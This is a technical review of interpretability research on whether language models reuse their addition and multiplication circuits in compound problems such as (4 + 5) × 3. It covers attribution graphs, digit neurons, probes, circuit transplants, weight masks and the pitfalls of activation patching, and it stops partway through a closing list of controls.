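In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used attribution graphs to study the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, and their published analysis covers (4 + 5) × 3. An attribution graph shows which learned features are active on a prompt and how strongly each contributes to later features and to the answer.

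For 36 + 59, the graph has two pathways. One estimates the size of the result, using features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. The other finds the last digit, using a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. The researchers call these "lookup table" features, because each links a pair of inputs to a result. Together, the two pathways give 95.

The feature for 6 and 9 also fires in texts that contain no explicit addition. In a table of astronomical observations, it fires where the model predicts 45 as the end minute of a period that began at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes. It also fires in citations of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year of publication. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the first volume. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from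 1995 to 1998. The feature therefore has the same response pattern in both settings and a similar effect on the last digit.

The compound problem's prompt was a line of Python code ending just before the value of (4 + 5) * 3, which the model correctly completed with 27. According to the graph, the features for 4 + 5 have two opposing effects. By default, they push the model to say 9, which works against the answer 27. But when other features indicate that the sum is part of a longer expression, the features for 4 + 5 also activate later steps that use the 9 to reach 27. This is the pattern expected from chaining, in which a shared unit responds the same way but its result is used differently.

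The evidence is one graph for one prompt, and the researchers call it suggestive. The features come from a separate network that they trained to imitate the model's MLP blocks, so the graph can miss parts of the model's real computation. To show that the model also reuses the multiplier, researchers would have to compare the later steps with the features active for 9 × 3 and test both with interventions.

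Other evidence makes it plausible that a model can store a number without writing it. Juan and colleagues split their 22-dimensional number subspace in Gemma4-12B-it into nine directions that the output layer reads to choose a digit and 13 that it does not. They then swapped the contents of those 13 directions between problems whose answers begin with the same digit. The model still wrote that first digit, but in 77.6% of cases the second digit came from the other problem's answer. However, the stored information was the rest of a final answer rather than an intermediate result for a further operation.

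### Separate neurons for each digit

Claude's feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 deals with only one digit of the sum. *Modular Arithmetic* reports a similar division of labour among neurons in Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and OLMo 2 7B, all of which can write a three-digit answer as a single token. To find neurons for the units digit, the team grouped additions by their last digits, so that 347 + 231 and 217 + 651 both belong to the group 7 + 1. They then gave each neuron $i$ a Fisher score:

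$$F_i = \frac{\sum_c n_c\,(\mu_{i,c} - \mu_i)^2}{\sum_c n_c\,\sigma_{i,c}^2}$$

Here, $n_c$ is the number of problems in group $c$, $\mu_{i,c}$ and $\sigma_{i,c}^2$ are the mean and variance of the neuron's activation within the group, and $\mu_i$ is its overall mean. The score is high if the activation varies a lot between groups but little within them. The team repeated this for tens and hundreds.

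The Fisher score measures only what a neuron responds to, so the team used patching to test whether the neurons affect the answer. In one example, the model computes 347 + 231 = 578, and the team replaces the activations of the units neurons with those from 261 + 512 = 773. Only the last digit of the answer changes, giving 573. In Llama-3-8B, such patches produced the intended answer in 51% of additions for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. The rates were lower in Llama-3-70B, between 15% and 33.5%. Patches that should have caused a carry mostly changed the target digit but not the next one, so other parts of the model probably handle carries.

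In Llama-3-8B, these groups include about 60% of the MLP neurons in the relevant layers, far more than the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues found sufficient. Many neurons in these groups may respond to a digit without contributing much to the answer, which is a reason to combine response patterns with attribution scores.

Addition and subtraction mostly use different neurons for the same digit. Of the 100 highest-scoring neurons per layer, the two operations shared an average of 19% for units, 9% for tens and 20% for hundreds. *Modular Arithmetic* describes this overlap as low, although chance would give less than 1%. Sums and differences can still share a format, as Juan and colleagues found in Gemma, because different neurons can write to the same directions. Comparing neurons would miss this kind of sharing.

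Digit neurons offer another test of compound arithmetic. In (14 + 25) × 3 = 117, the inner sum is 39. Suppose researchers patch the units-digit neurons with their activations from 12 + 34 = 46. If the model uses these neurons to compute the inner sum and then multiplies, the inner sum becomes 36 and the answer 108. If the patch affects only the last digit of the final answer, the model should output 116.

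### Probes trained on plain sums

Probes can test for a shared format without identifying any neurons. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) trained probes on three-digit additions in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. From activations at the = sign, the probes could recover the hundreds digit of the model's answer, and the correct digit when the model was about to get it wrong. Error detectors using the same activations predicted with over 90% accuracy whether the digit would be right, compared with 50% for guessing.

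The team then applied these detectors, without further training, to the model's written-out solutions to school-style word problems that needed only addition. When the model wrote each step as an equation, the detectors were right about 85% of the time, nearly as often as detectors trained on such steps. The best detector was right 72% of the time when the model wrote its steps in ordinary language. The model therefore seems to represent results similarly in plain sums and in written-out steps.

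Sun and colleagues also considered whether their probes might be doing the addition themselves. The probes decoded the operands almost perfectly in layer 5, but decoded the sum well only in much later layers. If the probes could simply add the operands, they should have decoded the sum early too. The researchers conclude that the probes probably refine partial information about the result that the model has already computed.

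This transfer is not evidence of reuse within a single forward pass, because the model writes the steps out. To test for such reuse, researchers could train a probe on plain sums and apply it, without retraining, to (4 + 5) × 3 at each layer and position. In a plain sum, the result of the addition is also the number the model is about to write, so the probe might detect either the inner sum, 9, or the final answer, 27. A probe for the last digit would distinguish them, because it should output 9 where the model represents the inner sum and 7 where it represents the answer.

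## Transplanting, isolating and combining circuits

Researchers use ablation, patching and attribution to study a circuit inside the model that learned it. They can also extract the circuit and copy its weights into another model, run it by itself on inputs from a new task, or join it to a second circuit and test the pair on a problem that neither solves alone.

Each experiment supports a different conclusion if it succeeds with the circuits for 4 + 5 and 9 × 3:

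| Experiment | What success shows | What it leaves open about an ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the adder's weights into a new model and train it on (a + b) × c | Training can build a solution around an existing adder | Whether training would do this without the head start |
| Run the multiplier alone on the 9 from (4 + 5) × 3 | The multiplier can use the 9 in that format | Whether the full model sends the 9 there |
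| Join the two circuits and ablate everything else | The joined parts are enough to produce 27 | Whether the full model reaches 27 the same way |

### Moving an adder into a new model

The most detailed transplant involves addition and subtraction. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained 46 transformers with about ten million parameters each on numbers of 5 to 15 digits, with each digit as a separate token. Of these models, 29 made fewer than ten mistakes in a million problems.

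To make each of 14 models, the team copied the weights of a trained addition model into a new, usually larger model and set the remaining weights randomly. They then trained the whole model on 80% subtraction and 20% addition, and most of the 14 soon did both accurately.

The team counted nodes to find out what had happened to the adder. A node is an attention head or an MLP layer at one token position. One of the models used 96 nodes, 48 of which came from the addition model. The table shows how many of these nodes took part in each kind of problem. The team treats subtraction problems with positive and negative answers as two kinds because the digits come out differently, and the table does the same.

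| Problem | Inserted nodes used (of 48) | Other nodes used (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 42 | 19 |
| Subtraction, positive answer | 40 | 30 |
| Subtraction, negative answer | 29 | 24 |

At least 34 of the 48 inserted nodes must serve both addition and subtraction with a positive answer, because 42 + 40 − 48 = 34. The other nodes do more for subtraction than for addition.

The inserted nodes also changed what they compute. A node that had added two digits $D$ and $D'$ typically learned three operations:

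$$(D + D') \bmod 10 \qquad (D - D') \bmod 10 \qquad (D' - D) \bmod 10$$

For the digits 7 and 4, the results are 1, 3 and 7. The model computes several of these in parallel and selects one according to the operator and the sign of the answer. Nodes that had handled carries also learned to handle borrows.

This is extensive locational reuse, but functional reuse is weaker because the nodes read the same digits and use them differently. Addition and subtraction also differ in format. In one model, both kinds of subtraction represent the borrow along nearly the same direction (cosine similarity of about 0.9), while addition represents the carry along an almost unrelated direction (about 0.21).

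Starting from addition weights makes reuse more likely. Training changes weights in small steps, each of which reduces the error a little. An inserted node already attends to the right pair of digits, so a small adjustment can make it useful for subtraction, whereas a random node must first learn which digits to attend to. The addition problems in the training data also make training less likely to overwrite the adder. Quirke and colleagues placed the adder in the first layers and heads because they expected this to encourage reuse.

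The transplant alone therefore can't show that a model would reuse its adder without help. To test this, the team trained nine models on both operations from random weights, and these models also developed nodes used for both. The transplant didn't reduce the number of nodes the models used. Among six-digit models with three layers and four heads per layer, the one trained from scratch used 80 nodes, and the three that started from addition weights used between 89 and 108.

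In a stricter version, the team restored the adder's original weights every 100 training steps, so it could contribute to subtraction only through the computations it used for addition. A six-digit model trained this way made about 3,120 mistakes per million subtractions, compared with five or fewer for six-digit models whose inserted weights could change. It still solved 99.7% of subtractions, but its two extra layers could have computed much of the answer.

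None of these models had to combine the operations in one problem, such as (7 + 4) − 3. The experiments show that a model can use the same parts for different operations in separate problems, which is easier than passing the result of one operation to another.

### Frozen weights in combined expressions

*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) comes closer to compound arithmetic. It studies grokking, in which a small model memorises its training examples and only much later begins to solve new ones. Models are slow to grok modular expressions such as 2a + b and ab + b, especially when trained on only 30% of the possible examples.

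Parts of models that had already grokked a single operation sped this up, even though their weights stayed frozen:

- Embeddings from an addition model, which are the vectors that represent the numbers, helped with 2a ± b and 2a ± 3b.
- A transformer from a multiplication model helped with ab ± b.

Frozen parts cannot adapt, so they must have been useful as they were. But embeddings only supply a format for numbers, so the first result is stronger evidence for a shared number format than for a shared addition circuit.

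The second result looks more like reuse of a multiplier, but ab + b equals (a + 1)b, so a model could learn to encode each a as a + 1 and use the multiplier without a separate addition step. Similarly, 2a + b is a single addition for a model that encodes a as 2a. This shortcut does not work for (a + b) × c, because the first factor depends on two numbers. Freezing a multiplier and training a model on (a + b) × c would therefore be a better test.

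### Isolating circuits with weight masks

Running a circuit alone in its original model avoids the initial advantage that a transplant provides. Csordás and colleagues do this with individual weights. They argue that two tasks can share a neuron without sharing the weights that do the calculation, in which case the neuron mostly just passes signals along.

They first train a network on the whole task and freeze it. They then give each weight $w_i$ a switch $b_i$ that either keeps or removes it:

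$$w'_i = b_i\, w_i, \qquad b_i \in \{0, 1\}$$

The switches are all that they train in the second stage, using only one part of the task, such as addition. Each switch has an adjustable number $l_i$ that sets its probability of being on, and the training minimises

$$L_{\text{addition}} + \alpha \sum_i l_i$$

The first term measures errors on addition, and the second penalises keeping weights. The resulting mask marks the weights needed for addition. Lepori and colleagues used a similar search to find the weights they ablated.

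Csordás and colleagues test networks for specialisation, which means using different weights for different operations, and reuse, which means using the same weights wherever the same operation occurs. They measure both mainly through accuracy, first with only one operation's weights and then without them.

To test specialisation, they trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers modulo 100, using the same input and output units for both operations. The two masks shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the middle, and multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition. An ordinary feedforward network that kept only its addition weights tended to add the numbers even when the input asked for multiplication. An LSTM, a recurrent network that processes its input over several steps, usually gave invalid answers instead, which suggests its two operations were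 more intertwined.

Reuse was tested with the double addition task described earlier, in which a feedforward network with separate inputs and outputs for each sum had learned addition separately for each pair. In another version, an LSTM received the two pairs of numbers one after the other, so it could have used one addition circuit for both. But removing the weights for the first sum cut accuracy on that sum to 4% and left accuracy on the second at 96%.

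Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are. This may also explain why addition and subtraction share so many nodes in Quirke and colleagues' models, where both operations read the same digits and write their answers in the same places.

Networks may also fail to share circuits because they have room for another copy. In another experiment, a network learned to recognise handwritten digits whose pixels were scrambled in a different order for each task. It could have learned a new first layer to unscramble the pixels and reused the other layers, but the tasks shared few weights until the network ran out of free ones. When the team made the search favour weights from earlier tasks, the tasks shared many more weights in the later layers. A network that can reuse a circuit may therefore still not do so under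 ordinary training.

The team trained a transformer to translate commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and it also used separate weights for combinations that follow the same rules.

Csordás and colleagues also describe an advantage of reuse that could serve as a behavioural test. Suppose a model trains on a × b and (c + d) × e, with every number between 1 and 9. A shared multiplier would be trained on first factors of up to 18 from the compound problems, so it should be able to solve 15 × 3. A separate multiplier for single operations would be trained only on factors up to 9.

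### One adder for numbers and variables

Attention can make sharing easier, because a head can fetch numbers from different positions and pass them through the same weights. The model that Exoo and colleagues trained shows this clearly. Its prompts assign numbers to variables and then ask for a sum, as in `c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19 = ?`. Addition is modulo 59, and the sum can contain two numbers, a number and a variable, or two variables.

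The model has two layers with one attention head each, and only the second layer has an MLP block. It solves b + 19 as follows:

1. In layer 1, each assigned number attends to the variable just before it, so the position of the 17 now also carries information about b.
2. In the same layer, the = sign attends to the two operands, b and 19, and picks up information about b.
3. In layer 2, the = sign attends to the 17, because both positions carry information about b, and to the 19.
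4. The head copies the two numbers to the = sign, and the MLP block adds them to get 36.

To rule out memorisation, the team excluded about 30% of the 3,481 possible pairs of numbers from training. If they excluded 1 + 3, they also excluded every version with variables, such as c = 1, c + 3. Some variables also appeared on only one side of the plus sign in training. The model solved 99.4% of test problems with excluded pairs and 99.6% of those with variables in excluded positions.

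#### Testing for a shared adder

A model with separate adders for numbers and variables might also reach this accuracy. The team therefore compared the vectors that enter the MLP block in matched prompts, such as "3 + 4" and "b = 3, b + 4". These vectors were very similar, much more so than vectors from prompts with different sums. Since an MLP block always computes the same output from the same input, this is strong evidence that the same neurons add the numbers in both cases.

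The team then isolated the adder from the rest of the model:

$$\text{logits} = W_U\, \text{MLP}_2\big(OV_2(a) + OV_2(b)\big)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the embeddings of two numbers, $OV_2$ is the transformation that the layer 2 head applies to what it copies, and $W_U$ turns the result into logits. This small part of the model answered 3,479 of 3,481 additions correctly (99.94%).

On its own, this result shows only that the isolated part can add. But the team also found that the vector entering the MLP block in the full model pointed in almost exactly the same direction as $OV_2(a) + OV_2(b)$, so the adder receives nearly the same input there as in the isolated test. Linear probes could predict the answer after the MLP block but not before it.

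The architecture made reuse likely, because a model with one MLP block cannot have a second adder in another layer. The model could still have used different neurons in that block for variables, but this is implausible because the inputs are similar.

#### How the adder gained a second source of operands

The model learned to add plain numbers in the first 5,000 training steps. It learned to use variables mostly between steps 5,300 and 5,400, when the = sign began to attend to them properly. Some of the excluded positions caused errors until about step 16,000.

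Exoo and colleagues explain mathematically how an existing adder can guide this process. They analyse a simplified model that can already add, and in which layer 1 already links variables to their numbers. One training step on problems with one variable changes the matrix that controls attention in layer 2 mainly by adding

$$\sum_v k_v\,(k_v + p)^\top$$

where $k_v$ is the vector that layer 1 writes for variable $v$, and $p$ marks the position of the = sign. If these vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the new term gives the number assigned to b a score of 2 in the problem b + 19. One point comes from the matching variable and one from $p$. Numbers assigned to other variables score only 1, so attention shifts towards the right number. The adder matters because the training signal passes through it, and attending to the right number makes its output more accurate.

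The model still needed some training on the combined task, and it generalised to all problems with two variables only if training included at least about one such problem for every five plain additions.

#### From variables to intermediate results

This experiment combines looking up a variable with one addition, so it is not compound arithmetic as defined here. The difference matters because a number assigned to a variable is already in the prompt. A 17 that the model looks up starts with the same embedding as a 17 written in the sum, and the same head copies both, so they reach the adder in the same format. In (4 + 5) × 3, the model has to compute the 9 because it has no token in the prompt, and the result may not be in the format the multiplier needs.

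The detailed analysis also covers only one trained model, although accuracy developed in a similar way in a second run.

Researchers could compare (4 + 5) × 4 with 9 × 4 by measuring how similar their vectors are just before the MLP blocks that multiply. A good control would be 12 × 3, which also equals 36. If the vectors for (4 + 5) × 4 resemble those for 9 × 4 much more than those for 12 × 3, the similarity cannot come from the answer alone. Researchers could then run the multiplication circuit by itself on the 9 from the compound problem.

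### Joining two circuits

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, tested whether two circuits together can do something that neither can do alone. They trained a transformer with 58 million parameters to edit strings of symbols. For the string A B C D, six of its operations give the following results:

| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| Copy | A B C D |
| Echo | A B C D D |
| Repeat | A B C D A B C D |
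| Reverse | D C B A |
| Swap | D B C A |
| Shift | B C D A |

To find the circuit for each operation, they trained a switch for every neuron's output and replaced the outputs of switched-off neurons with their means. They then joined pairs of circuits by keeping every neuron that belonged to either one. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of one such pair on five operations:

| Operation tested | Swap circuit | Repeat circuit | Joined circuit |
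|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 27 | 12 | 56 |
| Shift | 7 | 1 | 31 |
| Echo | 0 | 6 | 13 |
| Swap | 94 | 21 | 84 |
| Repeat | 0 | 86 | 0 |

The joined circuit reversed strings much better than either of its parts, but it completely lost the ability to repeat them. The most striking gain came from joining the repeat and reverse circuits, which together reached 78% on echo, a task neither could perform alone.

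Mondorf and colleagues suggest that adding the second circuit may move the first circuit's activations into a form that suits another operation. A simpler possibility is that, because the full model had learned all of these operations, the neurons it uses for echo are spread across the circuits for repeat and reverse. Joining those circuits would then bring back enough of the echo circuit for it to work, even if the model never performs echo by repeating and reversing.

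Swap and reverse give the same result for strings of up to three symbols, which may account for part of the swap circuit's 27% on reverse. The order in which two circuits are joined also matters, because neurons outside both circuits take their mean values from the first circuit's task, and these values can affect the result.

For arithmetic, researchers would join the circuits for 4 + 5 and 9 × 3, ablate everything else, and test the joined circuit on (4 + 5) × 3. They would need to compare it with other joined circuits of the same size, such as addition with subtraction, or multiplication with random components. They should also check that it still solves 4 + 5 and 9 × 3, since joining circuits can destroy their original abilities.

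If the joined circuit answers 27, patching in the 8 from 2 + 6 can test whether it adds first, then multiplies. The patch also needs to work in the full model, because ablating everything else may have forced the joined circuit to use a route that the full model does not normally take.

A failure could simply mean that one of the circuits is incomplete. When Quirke and colleagues kept only the nodes they had identified in a six-digit model, the model retained about 50% of its accuracy on subtractions with positive answers and 37% on those with negative answers. Restoring roughly ten attention heads brought both to at least 94%. The original search had missed these heads because several performed the same function, so removing any one had little effect. A joined circuit for (4 + 5) × 3 could fail for the same reason, so researchers should look for such groups of heads before concluding that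 the model does not combine its addition and multiplication circuits.

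## Why apparent reuse can be misleading

Six kinds of error can make a model appear to reuse its circuit for 4 + 5 in (4 + 5) × 3 when it does not. Testing a joined circuit can mislead because the circuit can output 27 through steps that the full model never uses. The other tests can mislead in similar ways.

### Shared reading and writing

In both 4 + 5 and (4 + 5) × 3, the model has to read the 4 and the 5 and output a number. Components that do only this increase the overlap between the two circuits, and ablating them ruins both answers, even if the model adds 4 and 5 differently in each problem.

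Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, found apparent reuse that has two possible explanations. They gave Pythia-410M sequences with different numbers of Bs and Cs and looked for attention heads through which the counts affected its preference between "yes" and "no". They then ablated eight of these heads while the model read 16 short reports and judged whether more of them supported one state, such as "open", than another. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 when they ablated random heads from the same layers. The heads could be weighing evidence in both tasks, but they could also be helping to produce the "yes" or "no" answer that both tasks require. Li and colleagues say their results cannot separate these explanations.

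They also tested what happens when only the answer words change. Heads chosen with the answers "various" and "successful" accounted for 77% of the effect of the counts when the answers were "yes" and "no", but only 38% when they were "cat" and "dog". The counting was the same, so the heads' influence depends partly on which words the model has to write. That doesn't explain the whole drop, since even heads chosen for "cat" and "dog" accounted for only 64%. The search may also favour components that write the answer, because it first ranks heads by how directly they push towards one answer word over the other.

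A shared stage that writes out numbers could also explain why an arithmetic circuit is necessary but not sufficient for a correct answer. De Varda and colleagues conclude that they can predict failure in a new number format more confidently than success. Neurons that write numbers would produce this asymmetry, because the model needs them to give any correct answer, but they do not compute that answer.

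To control for this, researchers can vary the reading and writing separately from the calculation. They can identify the reading components with tasks that include the same expression but don't require calculating it. To identify the writing components, they can ask yes/no questions such as "Does (4 + 5) × 3 equal 27?", using a near miss such as 24 in half of them. If ablating the addition circuit harms the numerical answers but not the yes/no answers, it probably impaired the writing of numbers rather than the calculation.

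### Patches that carry operands or a finished answer

A patch can produce the predicted answer without moving the intermediate result. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, 2023) learned a separate direction in GPT2-XL's activations for each pair of facts. Patching along one of these directions from a donor prompt about the Colosseum into a prompt about the Eiffel Tower made the model answer "Rome" instead of "Paris". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, 2024) object that a dummy model that always returns the donor prompt's answer would fit this result equally well. They add that a direction trained and tested on the same pair of facts probably would not work for other pairs.

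The same can happen with (4 + 5) × 3 if the donor is (2 + 6) × 3. Chaining would give 24, which is also the donor's own answer. The table shows what the model should answer with different donors, depending on what the patch carries.

| Donor | The sum, 8 | Only the operands | The finished answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2 + 6) × 3 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| (2 + 6) × 5 | 24 | 24 | 40 |
| 2 + 6 | 24 | 24 | 8 |
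| (11 − 3) × 5 | 24 | 42 | 40 |

Only the last donor distinguishes all three explanations, because a recipient run that adds 11 and 3 itself gives a final answer of 42. However, if the patch also carries the minus sign, the run could subtract instead and give 24.

To check whether the recipient run had to recalculate the 8, researchers can repeat the patch after ablating the addition and subtraction neurons in later layers. If the answer is still 24, the run probably did not have to. A different answer is harder to interpret, because the ablation may also have damaged the multiplication.

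### Learned directions that open a new route

Distributed alignment search (DAS) rewards any direction that produces 24, whether or not the model normally uses it.

Makelov and colleagues explain how a direction can pass this test and still play no part in the model's normal computation. Patching along a direction works only if the donor and the recipient differ along it and if changing it affects the output. A learned direction can get these two properties from two unrelated sources:

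- A disconnected direction differs between problems, but no later component reads it.
- A dormant direction is the same for all problems, but would affect the output if it changed.

The misleading direction is their sum, scaled to length 1:

$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\left(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}}\right)$$

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has three hidden units and simply returns its input $x$:

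$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The first unit is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the number to the output. Suppose $x$ is the inner sum and a later layer multiplies $y$ by 3. Patching from a donor with sum 8 into a recipient with sum 9 then works as follows:

1. The recipient's hidden vector is (9, 0, 9) and the donor's is (8, 0, 8).
2. Along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, the two differ by $-1/\sqrt{2}$. All of this difference comes from the first unit.
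3. The patch moves the recipient by that amount along $v$, which lowers each of the first two units by one half. The result is (8.5, −0.5, 9).
4. The output is 2 × (−0.5) + 9 = 8, so the later layer gives 24.

The answer is what we would expect if the patch had replaced the sum, but the unit that carries the sum still contains 9.

#### An example in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on the gift-giving task. Heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the right name came first or second, and heads in later layers use this to choose the name. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between them but contributes little to the task. The block has 3,072 neurons and writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations are disconnected. The team used DAS to learn one direction in this block and another in the residual stream after it.

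The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured in logits. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What the team patched | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that affects the block's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP block | −8% | 0% |
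| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that three important later heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the MLP block loses most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed, while the direction in the residual stream loses little. The team tested both directions on new names and sentence templates, so overfitting to particular examples does not explain the difference. They also found an effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. They therefore expect almost any MLP block between two communicating components to contain a misleading direction.

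#### The reply

Wu and colleagues, whose team developed DAS, make three main objections. The first is that removing the disconnected part can also disqualify a genuine direction. In the toy network, the third unit carries the sum. Patching along only the part of its direction that affects the output moves $y$ from 9 to 8.8, while the full patch moves it to 8.

However, this calculation depends on using a direction shorter than length 1. The definition of the patch requires a direction of length 1, and rescaling to that length moves the output all the way to 8, so the genuine direction passes. The misleading direction then passes too, because this small network's output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer. The toy network therefore cannot show whether the check works. The GPT-2 result is more informative because that block's output has 768 dimensions.

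Their second objection is that the patch in the MLP block changed only 4.2% of answers in a model that is right 91.6% of the time, which they consider a null result. They also criticise the use of logits, because a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 reduces the preference for it by about 50% without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that several components usually contribute to a signal, so a component is important if patching it removes half of the preference, even if that patch alone rarely changes the answer.

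Third, Wu and colleagues object to the word "illusion". They see these directions as reflecting how networks really spread information across neurons. Makelov and colleagues concede that they have no definition of the true explanation, and that the block could contain two signals that normally cancel out. They think such cancellation is unlikely, because it would have to happen in nearly every MLP block between two communicating components.

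The choice of word matters little for testing (4 + 5) × 3. If two signals normally cancel out and a patch changes only one, the block still does not supply the 9 in an ordinary run, so the patch is not evidence of reuse. The teams also agree on the main measurements. In their experiment, Wu and colleagues changed about 70% of answers with a direction in the residual stream and 4% with one in the MLP block. Researchers should therefore learn the directions for a sum in the residual stream, which collects the output of all earlier layers. If they use an MLP block, they should also patch the whole block and check that the effect remains.

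#### Comparing patched activations with real ones

The patched vector in the toy network, (8.5, −0.5, 9), could never occur in a normal run, because the second unit is always 0. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that this problem is common. Suppose a model's normal vectors all lie on or inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Grant and colleagues tested three common kinds of intervention, including a form of DAS, and all of them moved activations away from their normal distribution.

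The shift is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can activate a hidden pathway that produces the predicted answer. Grant and colleagues therefore trained DAS with an added penalty that keeps patched vectors closer to normal ones. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, the penalty reduced the shift without lowering accuracy. They call the penalty an initial step because it reduces all shifts without identifying the harmful ones.

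Compound arithmetic makes this check fairly easy, because the state the patch is meant to create also occurs naturally. After a patch that puts an 8 into (4 + 5) × 3, the vectors in later layers should resemble those from unpatched runs of (2 + 6) × 3 and (1 + 7) × 3. The steering experiment on month questions, which needed number circles ten times their natural size, might well fail this comparison.

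### Maps that fit any algorithm

DAS normally uses a linear map, which rotates the vector so that a few of its new coordinates hold the sum. A more flexible map could also find sums that the model encodes in a complicated way. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that solves it. The proof makes four further assumptions:

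- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- In every layer, some set of activations can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.

Roughly, the map can identify the complete problem from the model's activations, compute the answer the algorithm would give after an intervention, and output activations that produce that answer. For (4 + 5) × 3, one map could appear to show that the model forms a 9, and another that the same model forms 12 and 15, but we would learn little about the model from either.

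The paper's experiments show that such maps can be learned in practice. In the gift-giving task, a flexible map matched an algorithm perfectly to Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. It also largely matched the algorithm to trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which had never learned the task. The linear maps followed a 410-million-parameter model's real performance more closely during training, although they sometimes scored higher than the model.

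The flexible map failed when tested on names that were absent from training. A similar control for arithmetic is to leave out every problem with an inner sum of 8 during training, then test the map on 2 + 6. Leaving out only some pairs of problems is a weaker control, because the map could still learn separately what to do with each sum. Researchers should also run the same search on a model with random weights.

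A linear map seems the best starting point for numbers because the circles that models use to represent them lie in planes, which a linear map can isolate. It could still miss a sum that the model encodes in another way, and the paper offers no principled rule for how flexible the map should be.

### One component, two different quantities

Even without a learned map, researchers can mistake a shared neuron for a shared calculation. Suppose a neuron fires for odd results. It fires for 4 + 5 = 9 and for (4 + 5) × 3 = 27, and makes the right answer more likely in both. It may look like part of a shared addition circuit, but in the compound problem it could be responding to the product, 27, rather than the sum, 9.

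Changing the multiplier to 2 separates these possibilities. In (4 + 5) × 2 = 18, the sum is odd and the answer is even, so only a neuron that tracks the sum should still fire. No odd multiplier can make this distinction, because an odd multiplier always leaves an odd sum odd and an even sum even. More generally, if a neuron tracks the remainder after division by $T$, the sum $s$ and the answer $s \times c$ have the same remainder for every $s$ whenever

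$$c \equiv 1 \pmod{T}$$

Multiplying a sum by 6 doesn't change its remainder after division by 5. For example, if the sum is 9, the answer is 54, and both have a remainder of 4. Problems with a multiplier of 6 therefore can't show whether a neuron tracks the remainder of the sum or of the answer. A multiplier of 11 creates the same ambiguity for last digits, because multiplying by 11 doesn't change a number's last digit.

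Matching activity is still not enough to show reuse. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work on GPT-2 XL in which neurons correlated strongly with a concept but had little or no effect on tasks that used it. So researchers also have to replace the neuron's activation and check that the answer changes as it should for the new sum.

A set of components chosen for one version of a task can also fail in another. Li and colleagues chose sets of eight heads for different orders of the symbols in their counting task, then patched each set in the other orders. The best result came within 11% of the full effect, but the worst left the model much further from the expected preference than no patch did. Researchers therefore cannot assume that heads that matter in one version have the same function in another.

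### Compound problems that need only one operation

In problems such as (4 + 5) × 1 and (9 + 0) × 3, one operation leaves the number unchanged, so a circuit for the other operation can solve the whole problem. These problems help to isolate one operation when researchers test them separately, but mixing them with other compound problems exaggerates reuse.

The effect can be large, because studies usually keep only the problems that a model solves. With numbers from 1 to 9, there are 729 problems of the form (a + b) × c, and 81 of them (11%) have c = 1. Suppose a model solves all 81 but only 20% of the other 648. About 211 problems remain, and 38% of them have c = 1. An addition circuit that solves only the c = 1 problems would score 38% on "compound arithmetic" without solving any problem that needs both operations.

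A simple filter removes every problem whose answer equals the sum, difference, product or quotient of two of its numbers. This excludes the 81 problems with c = 1 and five others, including (3 + 6) × 2 = 18, which a multiplication circuit could solve as 3 × 6 while ignoring the 2. Researchers should also report results separately for doubling, for multiplication by 10, and for problems with equal addends, such as (4 + 4) × 3, because models may treat these as special cases.

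Filtering does not remove every shortcut, so it helps to score problems in pairs. In their task with written reports, Li and colleagues asked each question in both directions, so that the right answer changed from "yes" to "no". The model answered 77% of single questions correctly, but got both questions right in only 60% of pairs. For arithmetic, one could pair (4 + 5) × 3 with 4 + 5 × 3 and keep only pairs in which the model answers both problems correctly, with 27 and 19, because a method that ignores the brackets would get one of them wrong.

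### The smallest set of controls

Three controls, used together, can address all six errors when testing whether a model reuses its adder:

1. **Use problems that need both operations.** Apply the filter for single-operation answers, and include several multipliers, both odd and even, so that properties of the sum differ from properties of the final answer.
2. **Patch the supposed adder directly.** Select the neurons that matter for 4 + 5 but not for 9 × 3 or for repeating an expression. Replace all of them in (4 + 5) × c with their activations from 2 + 6, and count how often the complete answer becomes 8 × c.
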